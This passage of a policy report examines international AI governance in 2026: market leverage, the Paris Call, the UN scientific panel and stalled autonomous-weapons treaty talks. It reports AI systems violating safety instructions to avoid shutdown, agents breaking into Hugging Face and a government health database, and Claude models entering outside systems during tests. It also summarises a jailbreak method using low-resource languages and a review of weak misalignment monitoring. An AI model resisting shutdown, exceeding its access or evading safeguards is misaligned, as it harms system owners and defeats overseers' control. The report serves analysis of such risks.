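| Chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands | The holders depend on American technology, customers or military protection |
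| Electricity and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Norway, Canada | Companies can build elsewhere, and Washington can refuse to let the chips leave |
| Minerals | Chile for copper, the Democratic Republic of the Congo for cobalt | Buyers have stockpiles and other suppliers, and China does much of the refining |
| Data | States with large health archives or little-documented languages | Developers have already copied most text on the public internet |

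The Democratic Republic of the Congo showed in 2025 that a poor state can move a world market. It suspended cobalt exports in February and replaced the suspension with quotas in October, and the price rose sharply. But it was seeking a higher price, which is easier to win than a say in rules about AI. Cobalt is also used mainly in batteries, so other industries suffered more than the AI industry did.

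Customers are the most widely shared source of leverage, and states gain more from them by acting together. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $200 million to build into a model, and each of six countries brings the developer $40 million in profit. If one country demands the safeguard as a condition of sale, the developer will leave that market. If all six demand it, refusing would lose the developer $240 million, so it will do better to comply. If two of the six drop the demand, only $160 million is at stake and the developer can refuse. The threat also fails if the six demand different safeguards, because the developer would have to pay for each one separately. Small markets can therefore barely bargain without common testing methods.

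Even a government with a large market may influence companies less than it hopes if they can meet its demands with extra paperwork. European data protection law affected practice elsewhere partly because companies had to rebuild their data systems for Europe and then had no reason to maintain weaker ones. Requiring companies to change an AI model itself might have the same effect, but they resist this kind of demand most.

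### The Paris Call and access to markets

Two weeks before Bridgetown, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of around 50 leaders, executives and researchers that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Companies signed it as well as governments, which is unusual for a diplomatic declaration. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three sets of commitments.

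The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. All signatories will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

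Some of this would help states outside the frontier considerably. A regulator in Freetown without its own laboratory could read test results published in a standard format. The shutdown promise covers unreleased models, which no customer's cut-off right could cover. The passage on damage across borders comes close to what Mottley asked for.

The wording of the Call, however, lets signatories avoid firm commitments. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories promise only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

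The list of signatories has grown quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By the Bridgetown summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not on the list at first, although Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The Dutch list was hardly representative, since Sierra Leone was the only African state on it.

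In a video message to Bridgetown, Macron proposed making access to markets conditional on agreeing to the Call's principles. This would bring a voluntary text closer to a rule. But if companies only had to sign, one such as Google could do so without changing anything. Governments would need to decide which tests a model must pass and who would check the results, and the Call leaves both open. Macron also cannot impose the condition alone, because France shares a single market and an AI law with the rest of the European Union.

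### What the middle powers have put into law

The survey of twenty middle-power jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues, with data to 30 July 2026, suggests that most governments have not yet used market access as a lever. Most of the provisions they found are not binding, and those that are often do not cover the companies that build the models.

Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, so a developer might dispute whether a law covers its model. The definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where they have the least effect. Prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Enforcement then has to wait until somebody has suffered harm. For instance, a court could punish a fraudster for cloning a voice, while the company that released the cloning tool had broken no rule.

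Four in five of the public bodies in the survey also had their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern, and incident reports go through channels that governments built for other purposes. A bank may have to report an AI failure to its financial supervisor while the model's developer reports it to nobody. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the survey's four areas, but only five have more than one in each.

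Schwab and colleagues cite research that found similar gaps in the Californian and European laws, such as no duty to report near misses. This suggests that the absence of a frontier developer does not fully explain the gaps. They conclude that governments could close gaps in their own laws before any international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. That seems right for reporting and definitions, but imposing a duty on a foreign developer is harder because the government has to be willing to refuse the product.

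### Leicht's critique

The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can constrain frontier AI at all. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers. He also argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. In his view, Europe's earlier technology rules spread abroad when few politicians elsewhere paid them much attention, and that is no longer true.

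Leicht adds that these states' position is getting worse. Without a frontier developer, they suffer the disruption that AI causes but capture few of the gains. In Leicht's view, domestic rules meant to constrain frontier development were always marginal and are now counterproductive, and seeking sovereignty over AI leaves these states on a "permanent periphery". Leicht would have them concentrate on how people and organisations deploy AI within their borders.

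The survey supports much of this critique. Middle powers have put few binding duties on developers, and even the European Union is struggling to apply its own. But the critique weakens the Bridgetown demands less than it first appears to, because a right to cut off a model and a requirement to test a medical chatbot in the local language before a hospital buys it are both rules about deployment. Leicht's advice does leave a gap, because rules on deployment cannot cover an agent that escapes during a developer's internal tests and breaks into foreign systems. States outside the frontier have already had to deal with this kind of event. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

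Schwab and colleagues also cite a study from Chatham House, a British research institute, arguing that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The incidents of 2026 are a modest test of that prediction. They helped bring about the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, but no binding rule has followed.

### American opposition to global governance

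The United States has rejected global rules on AI more and more bluntly. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to see AI mainly as an opportunity and to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" in the same week that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the UN to ask for it (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

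Trump made the most recent statement in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He conceded that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

This position has its own argument about legitimacy. Americans elect the people who write their laws, and a UN body that limited American companies would answer to governments that Americans did not choose, some of them unelected. This is a fair objection to a global regulator with powers over every state, but a weaker one to a duty to report incidents or compensate a foreign bank, because these duties would leave Congress free to decide almost everything about how Americans develop AI.

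Washington's position also leaves more room for other states than its tone suggests. Kratsios argued that countries should write their own rules for these technologies and build the capacity to understand and use them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. If Washington means this, Barbados could insist on a cut-off right in its contracts. It is much less clear whether Washington would tolerate twenty large markets doing the same. It could respond with tariffs or by delaying chip exports.

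China is friendlier to the UN and does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by experts at Chinese institutions together with a Cambridge researcher, argues at length for a UN-centred system. It also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which suggests one reason for China's interest, since a forum where most members want more access to technology is a good place to complain about American chip policy. Beijing risks little by supporting oversight in principle as long as American opposition prevents that support from being tested.

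### Wide talks and weak texts

More participants can mean a weaker text. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme. Where every party must agree, the result can be no stricter than the least enthusiastic party will accept. The World Internet Conference report supports wide participation but lists differences in countries' development, capacity and priorities among the obstacles to cooperation.

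Majority voting prevents a single state from vetoing a rule, but the rule then doesn't cover the states that vote no. Suppose the United States will accept a rule of strictness 2 on a scale of 10, while all other states will accept 5. Consensus produces a rule of 2 that covers every state, whereas a majority vote produces a rule of 5 that excludes the United States, which has 72% of the AI compute added since 2022. Multiplying strictness by the share of that compute covered gives 2 for consensus and 1.4 for the vote. This measure is crude, but it shows why diplomats accept weaker texts to keep every state in.

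The comparison changes if the states that voted for the stricter rule also apply it to whatever they buy. If their conditions covered even a fifth of American compute, the vote would score about 2.1, slightly ahead. If a majority writes strict rules but doesn't use its markets to enforce them, the rules mostly bind its own members. The argument about leverage therefore gives some support to the argument about legitimacy.

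Governments could also start with a small group and let others join later, as with the Paris Call, which remains open to new signatures. This gives the first members a stronger text but leaves later ones with less influence over it. A state that joins the Paris Call now has to accept wording that other governments and AI companies have already agreed on, which is what advocates of wide participation objected to in the first place.

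### Faster access and restraint

Guterres said in Bridgetown that AI models must not evolve faster than people's capacity to control their safety. At the same summit Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Many governments there would agree with both men. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's transport ministry instead stressed that the summit had heeded a call by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister to control frontier models, though the ministry also wanted the benefits shared more evenly.

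The two demands are partly compatible, since they mostly concern different models. A limit on the largest training runs would not stop a clinic in Ghana from using a model that already exists. Regional pools of processors could help the clinic without speeding up frontier development. In one possible bargain, developing countries would support limits on frontier AI and receive computing power and training in return. But the leading states would have to exercise most of the restraint and provide much of the money, and neither has offered to.

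The conflict arises in practice with open-weight models, which are cheap and let a ministry keep its data in the country, but whose safeguards are the easiest for users to remove. The signatories of the Paris Call acknowledge this risk and say they want to preserve the benefits of open development, but they do not explain how.

Approval rules can also slow access. If every country had to approve a model before it went on sale there, a company would probably start with the European Union and might never apply in Barbados. Small states could recognise one another's approvals, or those of a larger regulator, but they would then rely on tests that others designed. A limit on training could have a more lasting effect. If governments halted the training of frontier models today, the United States and China would keep the models they already have, while India, which hopes to build its own, would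 have to stop before it caught up.

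## What governments know about AI, and whether shared science changes their positions

Turnout at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 suggests that many governments had stayed out of earlier AI talks for reasons other than seeing no need for rules. The UN opened the meeting to all 193 members. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If Guterres's figure of 111 newcomers, reported by allAfrica, is right, about two-thirds of those countries had never before joined a discussion on AI.

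Guterres's figure is hard to take literally, because UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote. He probably meant talks outside the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN's advisory body, counts 118 states outside the seven leading AI initiatives. That count deliberately leaves out the UNESCO text and the two resolutions. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a newer body of forty experts, gives the same number, citing the UN's trade and development agency, but for countries "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". This is probably the same count. If so, the newer wording goes too far, because a state can discuss AI without belonging to any of the seven initiatives.

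Exclusion from invitation-only groups explains some of the absences, and cost may explain others. Sending two officials to six meetings a year at $5,000 per person per meeting costs $60,000, which would pay for several engineers in many countries. Some governments know about AI but care more about other things. Lacina Koné, who runs Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries and organisations promoting digital technology, told the Dialogue that "people don't want better AI, they want better jobs", according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

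The turnout in Geneva counts against the claim that most states see no need for rules now. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because the UN gave states a way to take part at the same time as AI became much harder to ignore, and either change could explain the turnout. Attendance also shows less about states' views because the meeting was easy to attend, lasting two days and committing nobody to anything.

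### What officials say they know

Speeches are better evidence of what governments know about AI than attendance is. On 19 June 2026 the scientific panel's two co-chairs briefed the General Assembly, and speakers for four groups of states and 30 individual members replied. The United States did not speak. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine transcript, records unusually frank admissions. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI. The delegate from Romania, a European Union member, said that "many of us actually don't understand what artificial intelligence is about".

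The delegates asked for quite different things.

| Speaker | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries | Finance, technology transfer, and access to data and infrastructure |
| India | As much attention to AI's benefits as to its risks |
| Kenya | Independent oversight of AI systems, and evidence on each use of AI separately |
| Russia | Ways to reduce inequality and keep humans in control, with military uses left out |
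| United Kingdom | Access to expertise, testing methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone" |
| China | Capacity-building as a core subject, and more open-source AI |

Few of these speakers seemed unaware of the problems AI could cause. Bangladesh's delegate named garment-making and outsourced office work among the jobs at risk. Nepal's delegate complained that the country inherits AI systems without any international means of assessing their standards. These are the kind of local concerns that, according to the epistemic argument, poorly equipped governments will miss. But the meeting provides little evidence about states that did not speak, and a speech on behalf of 134 countries is almost no evidence of what officials in any one of them understand.

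Figures on government staff with AI expertise are scarce. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Having a strategy is a poor measure of a government's knowledge, since a consultant can write one in a month. Testing officials would be more useful than asking them how much they know. A researcher could show them a draft clause, describe a chatbot used in their country and ask whether the clause covers it.

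The ability to test a frontier model is easier to observe. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Few other governments have a testing body that the developer of a closed model would consider worth working with.

### What companies disclose to the leading states

Even governments with testing bodies depend on companies for much of what they know about AI. The law requires some disclosures, but according to the panel, government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share.

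*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers work for METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI. Their only evidence was Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact the review, although it did neither.

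They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. An official in Washington or Nairobi who read only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

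Anthropic gave METR far more access for the following month's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), sharing a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Both reviews depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part. They cover different risks, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access changed METR's judgement.

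Companies also have gaps in their own knowledge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that recorded it. The company found the case only in August, so no government could have learned of it from Anthropic before then. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

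### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's main remedy for unequal knowledge of AI is its scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel's members review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts rather than doing experiments. They publish a report each year and can issue shorter briefs in between. They do not recommend policies or cover military uses.

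The forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and eight from Africa. Their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel would share knowledge and has no power to regulate. The United States, the state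 with the most AI expertise, perhaps objected because it expected shared knowledge to produce demands for rules.

Governments had already argued about how close they should be to the scientists on the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. The richer industrial countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, though four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American ones.

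Each side had a reasonable case. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. A minister cannot easily disown a summary that the ministry's own delegates approved, but those delegates can also weaken it. Oweke's account comes from one side of the negotiation, but it is clear enough that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution, which did not say how the panel's working rules would be made.

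Keeping governments out of the drafting also saves time. The experts appointed in February 2026 published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months later. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. At that pace, they would have reported in 2032 or 2033, when few people would still be using the models they had studied.

Even an annual report can be too slow to keep up with AI. The July report described AI systems that violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. In September the panel issued a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio said that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel could respond within about two months because a brief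 goes through less scientific scrutiny than an annual report. A government that dislikes a brief can therefore object that it was checked less thoroughly, as well as that the government had no part in the text.

The need for consensus makes the reports cautious. Members could record a dissent from the July report but not block it, and none dissented. Ressa told the General Assembly that the text would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people who have to agree settle on moderate positions.

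### What the panel can tell a small ministry

The panel can only summarise existing research, and most of it comes from rich, English-speaking countries. Economic studies mostly cover advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. In the United States, for instance, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Neither result shows how AI will affect garment workers in Bangladesh.

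The panel is more useful on language. Its July report found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises a brief the panel published in November, adds that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of these languages.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The model gave a harmful answer to fewer than 1% of the requests in English but to about 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried several low-resource languages succeeded with 79%. The likely cause is that developers trained the model to refuse using mostly English examples, so it could interpret Zulu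 requests more reliably than it could identify which ones to refuse. GPT-4 is now out of date and the rates for current models will differ, but the panel's findings suggest that the weakness persists.

The November brief recommends writing test questions with native speakers, so that a country can check models in its own languages. It also says that governments can benefit from AI without building a frontier model. They can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build small ones for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel found that local data would be the most reusable investment but currently attracts the least money.

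Some developing countries want the panel to study a more contentious subject. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) asks it to calculate how much value AI companies extract from those countries' data, and to examine how the countries could keep more of it. Danish works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. A credible number would help their negotiators, but the companies' home governments would also learn precisely what they stood to lose.

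### When shared science has moved governments

The political scientist Peter Haas developed the best-known theory of how such panels might change governments' positions. In 1992 he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project they want to advance. He argued that politicians turn to such experts for advice on complicated and uncertain problems, and that if the experts agree across borders and hold posts inside several governments, those governments start to want similar things.

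Haas's earlier study *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989) comes close to testing the epistemic argument. In the 1970s the states around the Mediterranean disagreed about pollution, and Algeria regarded controls as a threat to its development. The UN Environment Programme gave equipment and training to laboratories in the poorer countries. Marine scientists then gained influence in several governments, including Algeria's, which came to support the controls. Haas found that governments complied best where these scientists had the most influence. The influence could have run both ways, since a government that already meant to act might have promoted its scientists for that reason. Still, states changed position after they acquired expertise, as the epistemic argument predicts.

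The ozone layer is the most famous case. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs, before scientists had established what caused the hole over Antarctica. Haas gives much of the credit to a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, especially in the United States.

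Countries' interests also explain much of their positions. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), compared countries by how badly ozone loss or acid rain would harm them and how much it would cost them to act. These measures predicted the countries' positions fairly well. China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol until its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs. The science had become firmer by then, but both countries had made money a condition of joining.

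On climate change, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they formally agree on more of the science than on almost any other subject. The first IPCC report, in 1990, helped produce a framework treaty two years later. Governments have found it far harder to agree on who should cut emissions. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that required cuts from rich countries and none from developing ones. Some senators also doubted the science, but the resolution was about cost and fairness.

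Some kinds of knowledge seem to influence governments more than others. In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), Radoslav Dimitrov distinguished knowledge of a problem's extent, its causes and its consequences. Reliable knowledge of a problem's cross-border consequences mattered most, because governments need it to work out what they would gain from a treaty. States failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests even though they had plenty of evidence that forests were disappearing.

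By that standard, evidence that an AI agent tested in one country can break into computers in another should do more to advance international rules than evidence of bias in hiring software. But Haas's conditions are only partly met. Many leading AI experts work for companies, and few hold government posts in poorer states. The panel is not quite an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because its mandate forbids it to have a policy project.

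### Paying for expertise

Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries and close some of the gap, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. L'Orient Today reports that he promised to urge the General Assembly to set one up. The fund was still a proposal in late November. The sum is about 1% of American private investment in AI in 2025.

Divided equally among the 134 countries of the Group of 77, $3 billion comes to about $22 million each. That would buy about 700 of the Nvidia chips in the earlier example, with nothing left for a building to house them. It could instead pay twenty specialists $150,000 a year for about seven years. The Mediterranean case supports spending on people. But the Group of 77 asked in June for finance, technology transfer and infrastructure, while the United Kingdom, a likely donor, preferred to offer expertise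 and testing methods. The two sides would have to agree on what the money was for before it could help governments learn about AI.

National AI safety institutes give governments a less expensive way to learn about AI. The United Kingdom set up the first in 2023, and a year later ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network. In 2025 institutes from the network tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. A country without a frontier AI developer can contribute native speakers to such tests and learn the methods by taking part.

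Governments also pool expertise through the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that Bengio chairs. Thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominate its advisers, and the UN panel drew heavily on it.

An institute's independence is limited because a government can change the institute when its own views on AI change. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, though the institutes' staff had not found that AI was safe. The American institute became CAISI, with a brief that put more weight on competitiveness.

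### If every government had the same information

Suppose that each government's view of a rule is what it would really gain or lose from it, plus an error due to poor information. Shared science can remove only the error. If the real gains and losses have a standard deviation of $20 million, and the errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of $15 million, the governments' views have a standard deviation of $25 million, because the squares of the standard deviations add. Perfect information would reduce this to $20 million, a fall of only one-fifth, even though the errors were three-quarters as large as the real differences.

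The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the epistemic argument is right that poorly informed governments mostly underestimate the harm, better information would also make governments more favourable to rules on average. They could then agree that rules were needed but still disagree about the terms almost as much as before.

Ressa told the General Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the panel's work, and that members from every region reached consensus on the overwhelming majority of issues. The members did not represent governments and did not have to recommend policy. Governments responding to the panel have the same reports, but they have to decide who pays.

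The United Kingdom and the United States probably come closer than any other two governments to having equal information about frontier AI. Their institutes agreed in 2024 to share findings and have tested models together. Yet the British government supports the UN panel and has signed the Paris Call, while the American government voted against the panel and had not signed the Call when it was published. Unequal access to test results is therefore unlikely to explain their disagreement.

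Better information would probably settle some arguments, such as whether a particular model is less safe in Hausa or whether a draft threshold would cover that model. It would help less with arguments about how much danger to accept, because the evidence often comes too late. Bengio warned the General Assembly that governments will have to act before studies are complete, and two governments that read the same incomplete study can reasonably differ over whether to wait. Better information would do little to resolve disputes over who gets computing power, who pays for safeguards and whether the UN should have any authority over American companies. Most of the present disagreement is about these questions, so most of it would probably remain.

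## Which states have backed and blocked a treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2013, longer than for almost any other use of AI. The talks have produced an agreed description of the weapons and a list of possible rules, but in November 2026 governments still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Specialists have briefed their diplomats for most of that time, which suggests that ignorance is not the main barrier to rules.

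### The weapons convention and its talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, including one on blinding lasers. States choose which protocols to join, so they could add a sixth on autonomous weapons without reopening the others. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and more than sixty UN members are not parties.

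In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a moratorium on robots that kill without human control. The same year Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed by campaign groups in 2012, publicly launched its campaign for a ban. In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to take up the subject. After three years of informal meetings they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which every party may attend. In 2019 the group endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. An attempt to start treaty negotiations failed in 2021.

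Two years later the parties left that dispute unsettled and told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). Delegates could therefore discuss what a rule might contain before deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The states worked from a single draft under a Dutch chair. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Read literally, this definition includes the automatic guns that many warships use against incoming missiles. A navy that has relied on such guns for decades has good reason to argue over the wording, even if it understands the technology well. ThePrint quotes the draft's main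 safeguard as "context appropriate human judgment and control". That could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person sets the area and the time limit.

The number of states ready to negotiate from this draft grew from 42 in September 2025, when Brazil spoke for them, to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. By then, even the states most opposed to a treaty had accepted a common set of elements, after weakening it.

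### The November 2026 conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to start treaty negotiations. They wanted twenty-five days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their proposal listed no prohibitions and referred negotiators to the elements agreed in September. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

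The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was over whether observers such as the European Union could speak. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, calls their participation a long-standing practice. Delegates continued the talks informally to get around Russia's veto. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier.

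By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. Other reports give the number as nearly or about 100. The campaign's August count included a few states outside the CCW, so some of the 98 may not be parties to it. If all of them are, they make up 77% of the parties, more than the two-thirds needed to adopt a text at an ordinary treaty conference.

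*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last two days. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the sequence of drafts is specific, and other reports confirm its main points.

| Time | What the draft decision proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
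| Thursday evening | The same, but with the main terms in brackets and weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

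The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, and Jurist reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, acknowledged that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Negotiating a protocol would have committed the parties to aim for a treaty. Under the agreed wording, a state can spend two years elaborating an instrument and then maintain that it was only meant as guidance.

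Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Diplomats sometimes cite a lack of instructions as a tactic, and Løvold reports that delegates suspected Russia of doing so. Either way, another briefing on how the weapons work would probably not have changed Russia's answer.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that had wanted a treaty accepted the weaker text because they feared leaving with nothing.

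### Who opposed binding rules, and why

Reports disagree about who was responsible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, while a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) singles out the United States. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel. Stanciuc cites two EU diplomats who name those three states as well as the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey.

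These accounts are compatible if some states opposed a treaty without blocking the conference. One open objection is enough to block the conference, so a government that prefers soft law can stay quiet while Russia takes the blame. More states would therefore probably have refused a treaty than said so on the final night.

Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participants replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. The laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. A commander could perhaps make those judgements before launching a weapon into a small area for ten minutes, but it is much harder to see how anyone could make them for a weapon that searches a city for a week. Both sides can know exactly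 how a weapon works and still disagree about which uses to allow.

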